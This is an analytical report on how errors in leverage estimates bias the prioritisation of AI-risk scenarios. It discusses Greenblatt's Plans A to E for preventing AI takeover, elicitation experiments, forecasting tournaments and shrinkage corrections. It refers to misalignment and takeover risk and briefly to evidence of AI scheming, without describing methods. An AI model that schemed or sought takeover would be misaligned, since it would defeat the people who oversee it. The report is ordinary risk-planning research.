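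### When probable scenarios lose out

Errors in leverage estimates are no more likely to be overestimates for improbable scenarios than for probable ones. We therefore need a separate argument to show that weighting by leverage systematically underrates probable scenarios, and one such argument works under certain conditions.

Suppose the probabilities are right, the leverage guesses are all equally reliable, and a careful planner would halve any gap in leverage on a logarithmic scale, so that a ninefold gap becomes threefold. Scenario A has a probability of 0.1 and a guessed leverage of 9, and scenario B has a probability of 0.5 and a guessed leverage of 1. Multiplying probability by leverage puts A ahead by 0.9 to 0.5. If the planner holds B's leverage at 1 and corrects A's to 3, B leads by 0.5 to 0.3.

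Whenever such a correction reverses the order of two scenarios, it moves the more probable one up. The algebra is short. Let w be the fraction of each gap that the planner keeps, somewhere between 0 and 1. If A leads before the correction and B leads after it, then

log p_A + log L_A > log p_B + log L_B

log p_A + w log L_A < log p_B + w log L_B

Subtracting the second line from the first gives (1 − w)(log L_A − log L_B) > 0, so A must have the higher leverage guess. The second line can then hold only if B is more probable. Wherever the two rankings disagree, the uncorrected one therefore puts the less probable scenario above the more probable one.

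Probability estimates are noisy too. In early 2026, Greenblatt almost doubled his estimate of the chance of full automation by the end of 2028. If planners knew leverage well and probability badly, the argument would fail, because the simple rule would give probability too much influence and rank improbable scenarios with high leverage too low. In practice, both leverage and small probabilities are often off by large factors, which can push the probable scenario down further. If the five rivals' probabilities in the earlier example were also wrong by a typical factor of 2, some rival would come first about 84% of the time, ignoring the requirement that probabilities add up to one.

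The result can also reverse when some leverage estimates are less reliable than others. If planners understand leverage least in the most probable scenario, a correction should reduce a high guess for that scenario more than it reduces high guesses for the others.

Probability and leverage sometimes favor the same scenarios, as they do for someone who accepts both Levin's multipliers and the most aggressive forecasts of November 2026. In that case, overestimating the early scenarios' leverage would inflate their share of effort, but it would not push a more probable scenario down the ranking.

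A probable scenario can also be overrated, for example if its leverage is guessed to be 1 but is really one third. And an improbable scenario can deserve first place. One with a probability of 0.1 and a true leverage of 10 is worth twice as much as one with a probability of 0.5 and a leverage of 1. With errors of a factor of 3.2 in the larger leverage figure, the planner would rank the improbable scenario second about 27% of the time, which places the probable scenario too high.

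### Greenblatt's Plans A to E

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts scenarios by political will instead of by date, which gives a small test of whether planners who think about leverage neglect probable scenarios. It describes five levels of effort to prevent an AI takeover. Under Plan A, strong international cooperation allows about ten years for safety work. Under Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. Under Plan C, the leading AI company spends a lead of two to nine months on safety. Under Plan D, a small team inside the company does what it can with limited computing power, and under Plan E there is almost no dedicated effort.

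Charbel Raphael, who has criticised the framework on the AI Alignment Forum, gives a probability and a takeover risk for each plan. The last column below adds how much more leverage than Plan D each other plan would need to outrank it.

| Scenario | Probability | Takeover risk | Contribution to total risk | Leverage needed, relative to Plan D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 5% | 7% | 0.35% | 9 times |
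| Plan B | 10% | 13% | 1.3% | 4.5 times |
| Plan C | 25% | 20% | 5% | 1.8 times |
| Plan D | 45% | 45% | 20.25% | – |
| Plan E | 15% | 75% | 11.25% | 3 times |

Greenblatt concludes that most effort should go into Plans C and D, which together have 70% of the probability, so the probable scenarios were not pushed down the ranking here. If he had assumed that leverage was proportional to takeover risk, Plan E would have ranked second, with more than twice the contribution of Plan C. But a scenario can be high-risk without offering a good opportunity to reduce that risk. In Plan E, almost nobody is working on safety, so the main task is to build political will.

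This is only weak evidence against the general worry. Suppose all five scenarios truly had equal leverage and Greenblatt's guesses were typically off by a factor of 3.2. Plan D would lose first place about half the time, but either C or D would still come first about three quarters of the time, because they start with so much of the probability. He would therefore probably reach the same conclusion whether or not his sense of leverage is accurate. He also reached it by judgement, without ranking explicit leverage figures, so his result does not show what happens when someone applies the formula mechanically.

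*The current bottleneck is political will*, a 2026 post by the head of an AI policy think tank, reports that Greenblatt's newer estimate of takeover risk is about 19% under Plan A, up from 7%, and still about 45% under Plan D. Charbel Raphael thought 13% was too low for Plan B, since China might not give the United States time to slow down, and asked the AI model Claude for a rough re-estimate, which was about 27%, with a range of 15% to 45%. These are large proportional changes, but they would not change the ranking much. Even if Plan A's leverage rose in proportion to its risk, its contribution would be 0.95%, still less than a twentieth of Plan D's.

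The same post objects that the framework treats political will as fixed, when advocates could try to change it. In July 2026 Greenblatt and others published the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which lays out a version of Plan A where the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. They call it a recommendation, not a prediction, so it does not imply that they now think Plan A is likely.

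The value of working to bring Plan A about depends on how much the work can raise Plan A's probability and how much safer that world would be. A low starting probability therefore doesn't count against this work in the way it does against preparing for a world in which Plan A has already happened. Moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A lowers total takeover risk by 0.38 percentage points on the original figures and by 0.26 on the revised ones, so the estimated benefit has fallen by about a third. It is harder to guess how much advocacy it would take to move that one point.

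## How large the errors in leverage estimates are

Many of the examples so far assumed that leverage estimates are typically off by a factor of 3.2. Planners can mostly trust their rankings if the real figure is nearer 1.5, but if it is nearer 10, the top scenario may rank first largely by luck.

Nobody can compare a leverage estimate with true leverage, so the only evidence of error is indirect and comes from comparing estimates of the same thing, made by different people or by one person twice. If two estimates differ by a factor of 10, at least one of them is wrong by a factor of 3.2 (the square root of 10) or more. Disagreement therefore sets a minimum for the error but no maximum, because people who agree can all be wrong.

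### Two people estimate the same scenarios

In the note that defined the 2027, 2035 and 2045 scenarios, Forethought researchers Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill each gave numerical estimates of how good the future would be in those scenarios if AI does not take over. This is one component of leverage, because preventing a takeover is worth more if the future it saves is a good one.

They assumed that almost all the value lies in reaching a "near-best" future, and that four things must go right over roughly the next century to get there. Each probability below assumes that everything in the rows above it went well, so multiplying the column gives the value of the future. They left out further obstacles because they had no strong view on how those would differ between scenarios.

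| What has to go right | Taylor 2027 | Taylor 2035 | Taylor 2045 | MacAskill 2027 | MacAskill 2035 | MacAskill 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No group of fewer than 20 people controls almost everything | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a great-power war or engineered pandemic | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough of the people with power have good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
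| They reflect well and manage to trade with people who have other values | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Value of the future, as published | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Taylor's figures are three to five times MacAskill's. Nearly all the gap comes from the third row, where MacAskill gives some weight to the view that only people who already lean towards utilitarianism have good enough values. That lowers his figure for every scenario by a similar factor.

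A ranking of scenarios depends only on the ratios between them, and Taylor and MacAskill are much closer on those ratios than on absolute values. Taylor estimates that the 2035 future is 1.29 times as valuable as the 2027 one, and MacAskill estimates 1.54 times. Their estimates differ by a factor of about four on average, but after dividing that out, they differ by only about 20% on any one scenario. The factor of four would matter to someone comparing AI with another cause, but it mostly cancels when comparing dates.

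MacAskill and Taylor's agreement on the ratios is weaker evidence than it looks, because they work together and MacAskill credits Taylor with one of the arguments behind his numbers. Both also think that if AI arrives late, China is more likely to dominate and a tiny group is much more likely to seize control. If they are wrong about this, the mistake affects their estimates for 2045 far more than those for 2027. It could therefore distort their ranking of the scenarios, since only errors that the scenarios share cancel out.

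Taylor and MacAskill put little trust in their own ranking. They write that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on a different day, could easily have led them to rank the 2027 future highest. Taylor's lead for 2035 disappears if she lowers two of its inputs, one from 65% to 57% and the other from 55% to 48%, and she describes most of her inputs as "illegible guesses". The two had expected the future to be more valuable on longer timelines, but the exercise left them unsure.

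Their remark gives a rough idea of the size of the error. If "easily" means about one chance in four, the error in the 2035-to-2027 ratio would have a standard deviation of a factor of 1.5 on Taylor's figures and 1.9 on MacAskill's, because a quarter of a bell curve lies more than 0.67 standard deviations below its centre. If the errors for the two dates are independent, each date's error is a factor of about 1.3 to 1.6. These errors are small compared with 3.2, but they concern only one component of leverage.

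### The component without numbers

The other component is how much an effort would reduce the risk of a takeover. Forethought's note gives no figures for this, only a threshold. Leaving aside how probable each scenario is, Taylor's numbers imply that someone should prepare for 2027 instead of 2035 if they could cut takeover risk by at least 29% more in the 2027 scenario. On MacAskill's numbers, they would need to cut it by at least 54% more.

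Taylor and MacAskill think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start work now plausibly pass this test, but they are less convinced about funders. It is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in two years, and a slower transition would give funders more time to set up projects and perhaps to pay for AI workers, so they suggest that funders focus on scenarios closer to 2035.

For work that improves the future provided AI doesn't take over, such as preventing coups that use AI, they tentatively recommend the 2045 scenario, because a takeover seems less likely there and the improvement is more likely to count. The leverage of 2027 can therefore be high for a safety researcher and low for a funder. A planner who borrows someone else's multiplier, such as Levin's 3 for the years before 2029, may introduce an error before making any guess of their own.

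One input in the note shows how quickly uncertainty can build up. Forethought estimates that effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, has grown by 10–25% a year. At those rates, its resources would multiply by 2.1 to 6 over the eight years from 2027 to 2035, and by 5.6 to 56 over the 18 years from 2027 to 2045.

The high end of the range is 2.8 times the low end by 2035 and 10 times by 2045. Leverage would vary less than this, because each extra researcher or dollar tends to achieve less than the one before. Still, the widening range is a reason to expect larger errors from this input in late scenarios than in early ones.

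### Measured disagreement about research and grants

The most closely related measurements of error are for estimates of the value of individual pieces of work. In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, Sempere (2022) asked six researchers from the effective altruism movement to value 15 documents, ranging from a comment on an internet forum to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. Each researcher used an app that showed two documents at a time, and estimated how many times as valuable one was as the other.

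The researchers ranked the documents in a fairly similar order but disagreed about how much more valuable some were than others. The gap between the most and least valuable documents was about 5 orders of magnitude for one researcher and more than 12 for another, with an average of 7.6. Leverage estimates could have the same problem. Two planners may agree that early scenarios have the most leverage and still prepare for different ones, because the choice also depends on how much more leverage the early scenarios have.

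Individual researchers also gave inconsistent estimates. One researcher's chain of comparisons implied that one document was 400 times as valuable as another (2 × 100 × 2), but the same researcher put the figure at 33 when comparing the two directly. For another pair of documents, the ratio of their values was 10 by one route through the comparisons and 50,000 by another.

These errors are probably larger than the ones planners make about leverage. The participants spent only an hour or two on the task, some were unsure what "value" meant, and the documents had little in common. Planners compare the same kind of effort at two dates, which should be easier than comparing a forum comment with Shannon's work.

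Sempere (2022), in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, studied estimates closer to this report's subject. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, had made nine sizeable grants for AI safety in 2018. Six researchers estimated how valuable each grant had turned out to be relative to the others. Most of them made two sets of estimates, one with the app and one by comparing each grant with a reference grant. They then compared the reference grant with a year's work by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano.

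The researchers gave 90% intervals, ranges they thought had a 90% chance of containing the right answer. A researcher's two intervals for the same grant often did not overlap, which surprised Sempere. Many of the intervals spanned about a factor of ten. If two intervals of that width do not overlap, their midpoints are more than a factor of ten apart, so at least one midpoint is off by more than a factor of about 3.2.

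The researchers then compared their two sets of answers, and about a month after the first estimates most of them discussed the grants for an hour. Their final estimates mostly overlapped, but this is weak evidence of agreement because wide intervals overlap easily. For a grant to Oxford University for research on the global politics of AI, one researcher's final interval was 48 to 90, on a scale where all the grants together were worth about 100. Another's was 0.1 to 1,000, which would overlap with almost anything. A third researcher's was −16 to 54, so that researcher thought the grant might have done harm.

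Sempere thinks the intervals were generally too narrow. On a logarithmic scale, a 90% interval that spans a factor of ten corresponds to a standard deviation of a factor of 2. If he is right, errors in the estimates of these grants' relative value were often larger than a factor of 2, even after the discussion. He counts the agreement as only weak evidence of accuracy, because social pressure or groupthink may have produced some of it.

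Some errors are simple slips. As an alternative to relative estimates, Sempere calculated how much the Oxford group had reduced existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. He multiplied a 12% chance of artificial general intelligence before 2030, a 30% chance that it would then be built in Britain, a 90% chance that DeepMind would build it, and a 5-percentage-point increase in the chance of it going well. He got 0.081%, but the product is 0.162%, so he seems to have halved it by accident.

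He then replaced the single numbers with ranges and got 0.52%. He wrote that a roughly tenfold difference between such estimates should surprise no one. But the averages of his ranges multiply to only about 0.05%, which suggests a misplaced decimal point. The published 0.14 for Taylor's 2045 scenario has a similar but much smaller problem, since the inputs shown multiply to 0.157. Hasty calculations like these are normal in this kind of work, and few people check them.

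### What debate does to disagreement

An hour of discussion brought the estimates of Sempere's participants closer together, but he had picked people whose judgement he trusted, and several of them knew each other's work. The Forecasting Research Institute has also tried discussion with people who disagree far more.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a 2022 contest between 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. For four months they forecast various disasters and tried to persuade one another, with incentives for both accuracy and persuasiveness. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), AI experts gave an average 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, superforecasters gave 0.38%, and the two groups hardly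 converged.

The institute followed this up in 2023 with a smaller, more intensive project. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes how 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical worked on their disagreement for eight weeks. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried participant spent 31.

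The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 started at 0.10% and ended at 0.12%, while the worried group's started at 25% and ended at 20%. The gap shrank from 250-fold to about 170-fold, and many participants said the arguments they heard were not what changed their minds. Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the remaining disagreement, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might narrow the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues expected one of the best of these to close only about 5% of it.

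A 170-fold gap means that at least one group is wrong by a factor of 13 or more, but it doesn't show that leverage estimates have errors that large. The researchers chose the participants for their disagreement. Most of that disagreement was about how dangerous AI is overall, which raises or lowers the leverage of every AI scenario together and so mostly cancels when a planner compares them.

Some of the disagreement between the two groups does not cancel when scenarios are compared. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the probability of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or wellbeing, and the groups gave similar answers, 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The groups disagree about when the danger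 comes, and the timing affects which scenarios have the most risk to reduce.

Comparing people with each other also misses errors that they all make. The institute later checked 38 settled tournament questions and reported in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* that both groups had underestimated AI progress. Experts had assigned probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44% to the results that language models achieved on three tests, and superforecasters had assigned 9%, 7% and 20%. The experts did better, but a planner who used the gap between the two groups to estimate the error would have missed the error they shared.

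Surveys of people who already work on AI risk can understate disagreement even more. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* pointed out that people who think powerful AI is very far away are less likely to become AI safety leaders. Leaders will therefore disagree less about when it will arrive than informed people in general do.

### A simulation of ranked threats

*Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (2026), by the blogger titotal, gives the largest published estimate of the optimizer's curse in this area. It simulates a researcher who ranks threats to humanity by how likely each is to cause extinction.

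1. Draw the true risk of each of 100 threats from a power law, a fat-tailed distribution in which small values are common and large ones rare but not negligible. The smallest possible risk is 1 in 10 million. With the exponent of 2 that titotal chose, one threat in ten has a risk above 1 in a million, and one in a hundred has a risk above 1 in 100,000.
2. Multiply each true risk by a random error. On a logarithmic scale the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, so about two thirds of the estimates fall within a factor of 100 of the truth. Treat any estimate above 100% as 100%.
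3. Rank the threats by estimated risk and compare the top one's estimate with its true risk.
4. Repeat several thousand times.

The top estimate was typically about 60,000 times too high. The researcher would usually believe the top threat had about a 1% chance of ending humanity, when the true chance was around 1 in a million.

Most of this overestimate follows from the size of the errors and the length of the list. The expected maximum of 100 draws from a standard bell curve is about 2.5, so if all the threats were equally dangerous, the top estimate would typically be 100^2.5, or 100,000, times too high. The power law reduces this only to about 60,000, because true risks mostly vary by a factor of 100 or so, while the estimates vary by ten orders of magnitude.

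The choice of two orders of magnitude came from surveys. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal reports one in which AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction within five years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. titotal thinks some of this spread arises because people who care about existential risk often like to put a number on a question even when they know very little about it.

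The table shows what happened when titotal changed one assumption at a time.

| Change to the simulation | Typical overestimate of the top threat |
|---|---|
| 10 threats instead of 100 | About 1,000 times |
| 1,000 threats | About a million times |
| Errors one order of magnitude smaller or larger | Roughly 100 times smaller or larger |
| Exponent of 4, so that large risks are rarer | Little change |
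| Exponent of 1.5, so that large risks are more common | Noticeably smaller, but still very large |
| Estimates 1,000 times too low on average | Still ten times or more |

To make the effect disappear, titotal had to combine four favourable assumptions: a short list of ten threats, errors of only one order of magnitude, a much fatter tail and a strong tendency to underestimate every threat.

Even with the original settings, a longer list led the researcher to a slightly more dangerous threat, though the estimated danger rose far more than the true danger. When titotal cut the errors from two orders of magnitude to one, the top-ranked threat was truly about ten times as dangerous as before. Cutting them from three to two had made little difference, because with errors that large the choice is close to random.

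### Speculative and well-understood threats

Threats differ in how well people understand them, so titotal ran a second version with 50 "grounded" threats and 50 "speculative" ones. The true risks in both groups came from the same distribution. Errors were one order of magnitude for the grounded threats and two for the speculative ones.

In the median case, the top speculative threat looked 175 times as dangerous as the top grounded one but was actually about a quarter as dangerous. A grounded threat that ranks first out of 50 probably does so partly because it really is one of the worst, whereas a speculative threat that ranks first does so mostly because its risk was overestimated. The speculative threat's true risk is close to that of one picked at random.

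titotal applies this to Toby Ord's estimate, in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, that AI poses 100 times as much existential risk as nuclear war. Since 100 is less than 175, someone who agreed with both of Ord's estimates but thought the AI one much less reliable could still conclude that nuclear war is the greater threat. titotal does not say that Ord should conclude this, because that depends on how certain Ord is about each figure. The conclusion also depends on the assumption that AI and nuclear war are both random draws from one distribution of threats, which many people would reject.

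For leverage, a tenfold difference in the size of the errors would be extreme, since the scenarios are different dates for the same technology.

### Objections to the simulation

In the reply with the most votes under the post, dan.pandori thought the parameters explained the whole result. The most dangerous threat in the simulation is only about 100 times as dangerous as the least, which seemed to dan.pandori far too narrow a range, while errors spanning eight orders of magnitude seemed too wide. A longer list of threats could make the true risks vary more, but another commenter pointed out that it also creates more chances for a huge error.

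In response, titotal changed the exponent to 1.5 and reduced the errors to one and a half orders of magnitude. In one run with these settings, the true risks covered seven orders of magnitude, and the top threat's estimate was still about 10,000 times too high. Over many runs, the median overestimate was a little over 100 times. That is still a serious distortion, and titotal was right that the effect survives. But two fairly modest changes reduced the overestimate by a factor of several hundred, so the 50,000 in the title is not a measurement. titotal says in the post that the real figure could be orders of magnitude higher or lower.

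The assumption about true risks also presupposes part of the conclusion. With the original settings, a threat has a 1 in 100,000 chance of posing a true risk above 1%, so only about one in a thousand lists of 100 threats would contain such a threat. Under this model, anyone who believes that AI has, say, a 5% chance of causing extinction is almost certainly wrong, whatever their reasons. Jack_S objected to this in the comments. titotal accepts that the power law is the weakest part of the argument. Its main support is that many natural and human disasters, such as earthquakes and terrorist attacks, roughly follow power laws within a single type of threat, but the simulation applies the pattern across different types.

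The simulation also gives each threat an independent error, but pessimists tend to be pessimistic about many threats at once, and that shared part of the error doesn't affect the ranking. titotal based the size of the errors on the spread of experts' answers about single threats, which probably includes some of this shared pessimism and optimism. Taylor and MacAskill's estimates, for example, differ by about a factor of four in level, but by 20% once the shared part is removed. titotal expects that including correlation between errors would reduce the effect. But the experts may also all be wrong in ways that don't show up in their disagreement, in which case the spread understates the error.

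Jack_S also argued that AI is not just a random entry on a list that happened to get an inflated number. Several people identified the danger independently, often before anyone had ranked or quantified it. Researchers from separate backgrounds, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, later took it seriously because of the arguments. People have since updated on evidence, including AI systems' skill at hacking and signs of scheming, whereas the researcher in the simulation makes one guess and never learns more.

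titotal's post partly anticipated this. In it, titotal argues that the groups who put AI at the top are not independent, because the worry passed from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom in the early 2000s to effective altruism and then to everyone else. If an early guess was far too high, later groups could have inherited the error. Even if discussion had since reduced a 50,000-fold overestimate by a factor of 100, the estimate would still be 500 times too high. No experiment directly tests the probability of extinction, so nothing can settle the debate, as the persuasion tournament seems to show.

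This history is plausible, but a correct belief would have spread in the same way, so it shows only that a shared error could have spread. Jack_S has the stronger argument about evidence. No experiment can measure the chance of extinction, but several of the claims that lead people to expect it are testable, and some test results have since appeared. The sceptics in the 2023 study said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their views more than theory would. The forecasters' record also supports this argument, since those who estimated a lower risk from AI underestimated its progress by more.

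### Why leverage estimates should be less inflated

The simulation covers the size of threats, not leverage. A commenter called simon pointed out that priorities depend on what an extra dollar or hour achieves, which adds uncertainty about whether an intervention works. By that argument, leverage should be harder to estimate than risk. For comparisons between AI scenarios, though, there are two strong reasons to expect the opposite.

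The size of the overestimate depends partly on the number of options. A planner who divides the future by date usually compares three to five scenarios. Ord's book lists only ten threats, but titotal used 100 because researchers have also considered and dismissed many others, any of which could have made the list with a different error. Planners haven't rejected a large number of dates in the same way. If errors are still a factor of 100, the top estimate among five equally good options would typically be about 210 times too high, compared with 100,000 times among 100 options.

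The bigger difference is that comparisons of leverage have smaller errors. A researcher estimating the chance that an unprecedented disaster will cause extinction needs an absolute number, which could be 10% or one in a billion. Estimating leverage in 2027 relative to 2035 means comparing two versions of the same problem. The skill of the people involved, the difficulty of making AI safe and the importance of the long-term future affect leverage in both years, so mistakes about them largely cancel.

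Taylor and MacAskill's remark about a different day suggested that estimates of the value of the future are off by a factor of 1.3 to 1.6, taken here as 1.5. Errors in estimates of the reduction in risk have not been measured directly. Sempere's experiment on grants suggests errors of more than a factor of 2 after discussion and sometimes more than 3.2 before it, so a factor of 2 to 3 seems reasonable for planners who have thought about the matter. If the two errors are independent, their variances add on the logarithmic scale, and the remaining error in leverage is roughly a factor of 2.2 to 3.2.

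If the scenarios truly had equal leverage, errors of that size would typically make the highest of three to five leverage estimates about two to four times too high. The overestimate would be smaller if their leverage differed. The 3.2 in the earlier examples is at the upper end of this range. It could still be too low for planners who guess quickly, for scenarios as far off as 2045, or where a mistaken belief (about China, for example) pushes the estimates for early and late scenarios in opposite directions.

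An overestimate of two to four times can easily change a decision, even though it is tiny compared with 50,000. If Levin's multiplier for the years before 2029 is double the true value and his others are right, those years rank second instead of first.

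## How shrinkage corrects leverage estimates

If a planner suspects that the highest leverage estimate is two to four times too high, dividing it by three would be arbitrary, and it would leave the other estimates unchanged even though some of them are probably too low. Smith and Winkler proposed a more systematic correction, which they called "disciplined skepticism". *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes their instructions, which are to write down a prior for the true values and a description of how accurate the estimates are, combine the two using Bayes' rule (the probability rule for revising beliefs given evidence), and rank the options by their average values under the revised beliefs. If the prior and the errors both follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, this reduces to a weighted average.

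### The shrinkage formula

The weighted average has four ingredients, all in natural logarithms:

- x is the log of the leverage estimate.
- s² is the variance of the errors. If estimates are typically off by a factor of 3, s is the log of 3, or about 1.1.
- m is the centre of the prior, which is the log leverage a planner would expect of a scenario before seeing its estimate.
- t² is the variance of the prior, which measures how much true log leverage varies from one scenario to another.

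The corrected log estimate is

w × x + (1 − w) × m, where w = t² / (t² + s²)

The shrinkage weight w is the share of the estimate's distance from the centre that the planner keeps.

The weight w is the value of k that minimizes the average squared error of the compromise k × x + (1 − k) × m. The compromise's error is k times the error in the estimate, plus (1 − k) times the gap between m and the truth. These two errors are independent, so the average squared error is k²s² + (1 − k)²t². Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives k × s² = (1 − k) × t², and solving for k gives w. Rasmusen (2021), in *Understanding Shrinkage Estimators*, finds the best weight in much the same way. He points out that "shrinkage" is a slight misnomer, because only the distance to the target has to shrink, so an estimate below the target goes up.

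The weight depends only on the ratio of s² to t². If errors vary as much as true leverage does, w is 1/2. If the errors' standard deviation is twice that of true leverage, w falls to 1/5, and if it is half, w rises to 4/5. On the ordinary scale, the weight becomes an exponent. With a centre of 1 and a weight of 1/2, an estimate of 9 becomes 9^0.5, or 3.

The correction reduces the average squared error from s² to w × s², so a weight of 1/2 halves it. Walters (2024) explains in *Empirical Bayes Methods in Labor Economics* that, if both bell curves are right, no other way of combining the estimate with the prior gives a lower average squared error. But this improvement is an average over many scenarios. With a weight of 1/2, the correction helps when true log leverage is within about 1.7 prior standard deviations of the centre, which covers 92% of scenarios. For the other 8%, it makes estimates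 worse on average because it pulls rightly extreme estimates toward the middle. Walters accepts that someone who cares about one particular case, and fears the worst outcome, might reasonably keep the raw estimate.

### Median and expected leverage

People who apply the formula on a logarithmic scale can easily miss the last step, which is to adjust the result from a median to a mean. Converting w × x + (1 − w) × m back to the ordinary scale gives the median of the planner's revised belief about leverage, but the rule for choosing scenarios multiplies probability by expected leverage, which is the mean. The mean is higher because an error that doubles leverage adds more than an error that halves it subtracts.

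For a bell curve on the natural-log scale, the average is the median multiplied by e raised to half the variance. Walters's formula for the variance that remains after the correction is t²s² / (t² + s²), which equals (1 − w) × t². Half of this has to go into the sum:

log (expected leverage) = w × x + (1 − w) × m + (1 − w) × t²/2

= w × x + (1 − w) × (m + t²/2)

The term m + t²/2 is the log of the prior's average leverage. Estimates therefore shrink toward the prior's average and not its median. (In base-10 logarithms the extra term is about 1.15t² instead of t²/2.)

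Suppose the prior has a median of 1 and true leverage typically varies by a factor of 3, so the prior mean is about 1.8. If estimates are also typically off by a factor of 3, an estimate of 9 gives a posterior median of 3 and an expected leverage of about 4.1. An estimate of 1 is corrected upward, to an expected leverage of about 1.35.

### Why the corrected values do not disappoint

Suppose the planner knows each scenario's probability, calculates its expected leverage from the estimates and the prior, and picks the scenario with the highest product of the two. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post on Smith and Winkler's paper, proves that the average disappointment is then zero.

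1. Once the estimates are in, they settle which scenario the planner picks. Call it k.
2. Given those estimates, the average true value of scenario k is its corrected value, because that is how the planner calculated the corrected value. The average gap between the two is therefore zero.
3. This holds for every set of estimates the planner might have received, so it also holds on average across all of them.

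The proof that raw estimates lead to disappointment held the true values fixed and averaged over the errors. The argument for shrinkage instead averages over the true values, with the estimates held fixed. Smith and Winkler thought this was the right approach because a planner knows the estimates but not the true values when choosing.

Shrinkage can also improve a planner's choice of scenario. For any set of estimates, the scenario with the highest corrected value has an average true value at least as high as that of the scenario with the highest raw product. A planner who corrects first therefore does better on average if the correction sometimes changes the choice, and equally well if it never does.

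For example, suppose five scenarios are equally probable, their true leverage typically varies by a factor of 3 around a median of 1, and the estimates are typically off by a factor of 3 as well. The highest of the five estimates is typically about 6, while that scenario's true leverage is typically about 2.5. With a weight of 1/2, the correction replaces the estimate of 6 with its square root, which is about 2.5.

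*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* raises a puzzle about the proof. If the prior is extremely wide, w is close to 1 and the estimates hardly move. A planner who uses such a prior makes nearly the same choices, with nearly the same expectations, as someone who makes no correction, so it seems odd that only the planner avoids disappointment. The answer is that the proof averages over true values drawn from the planner's own prior. If true leverage varied as widely as the prior assumes, one scenario would usually be far ahead and errors would seldom decide the ranking. If it varies much less, the guarantee fails and most of the disappointment returns.

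Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* for Meta, which runs many experiments on its products and launches the changes that score well. They simulated 10,000 experiments and kept those with statistically significant gains. The raw estimates for these winners were too high on average, while estimates corrected with the right prior were centred on the true effects, even though the formula contains no term for selection. When the prior was centred in the wrong place, or the true effects came from a fat-tailed distribution, the corrected estimates could be worse than the raw ones.

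Shrinkage was also tested on 167 real experiments that Meta had repeated on new samples. Shrinking the original results with one common prior brought them about 12% closer to the repeats on average, and a version that shrinks extreme results less brought them 21% closer. Leverage estimates can't be checked against repeats in this way.

Shrinkage toward an ordinary prior would not be enough, according to Mudd and colleagues, if Meta tested a single change many times and an analyst looked only at the tests the change had passed. This kind of selection needs a separate correction. A planner would face a similar problem after collecting several guesses about one scenario's leverage and keeping the highest, or after reading only the guesses that someone found striking enough to publish.

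Shrinkage also corrects only for errors in the leverage estimates. If the probability estimates are noisy too, the highest product of probability and leverage will still tend to be somewhat too high.

### Levin's shares after shrinkage

Levin did not shrink the multipliers in his Multiplier post, so the following calculation is new. It treats his figures for decision importance as exact and raises every multiplier to the power of the same weight, w, so 3, 1, 1 and 1/3 become 3^w, 1, 1 and 3^−w.

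The planner can do this without knowing the prior's average leverage. If the weight w is the same for every period, each period's expected leverage is its multiplier raised to the power w, times the prior's average leverage raised to the power 1 − w. The second factor is the same for every period, so it cancels when the planner divides each product by the total.

| Weight w | Error variance ÷ true variance | Before 2029 | 2029–2032 | 2033–2036 | After 2036 |
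|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no correction) | 0 | 44% | 24% | 19% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 35% | 26% | 21% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 28% | 27% | 21% | 25% |
| 0.45 | 1.2 | 26% | 27% | 21% | 26% |
| 0.25 | 3 | 21% | 26% | 21% | 32% |
| 0 (ignore the multipliers) | – | 15% | 25% | 20% | 40% |

At a weight of 0.5, the early period's large lead almost disappears. That period has only three times the leverage of the years after 2036, which have 2.7 times its decision importance. Equal shrinkage keeps the leverage multipliers in the same order, but it can still change the ranking once they are multiplied by decision importance.

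The early period ranks first when 15 × 3^w exceeds 25, which requires a weight w above about 0.46. Between about 0.43 and 0.46, the period from 2029 to 2032 ranks first. Below about 0.43, 40 × 3^−w exceeds 25 and the years after 2036 rank first.

Since s²/t² = (1 − w)/w, these thresholds correspond to error variances of about 1.15 and 1.34 times the true variance. So the early period stays first only if true leverage varies between periods roughly as much as the errors do, or more. For example, if errors are typically a factor of 2.2, true leverage must typically vary by more than a factor of about 2.1. If errors are a factor of 3.2, it must vary by more than a factor of about 3.

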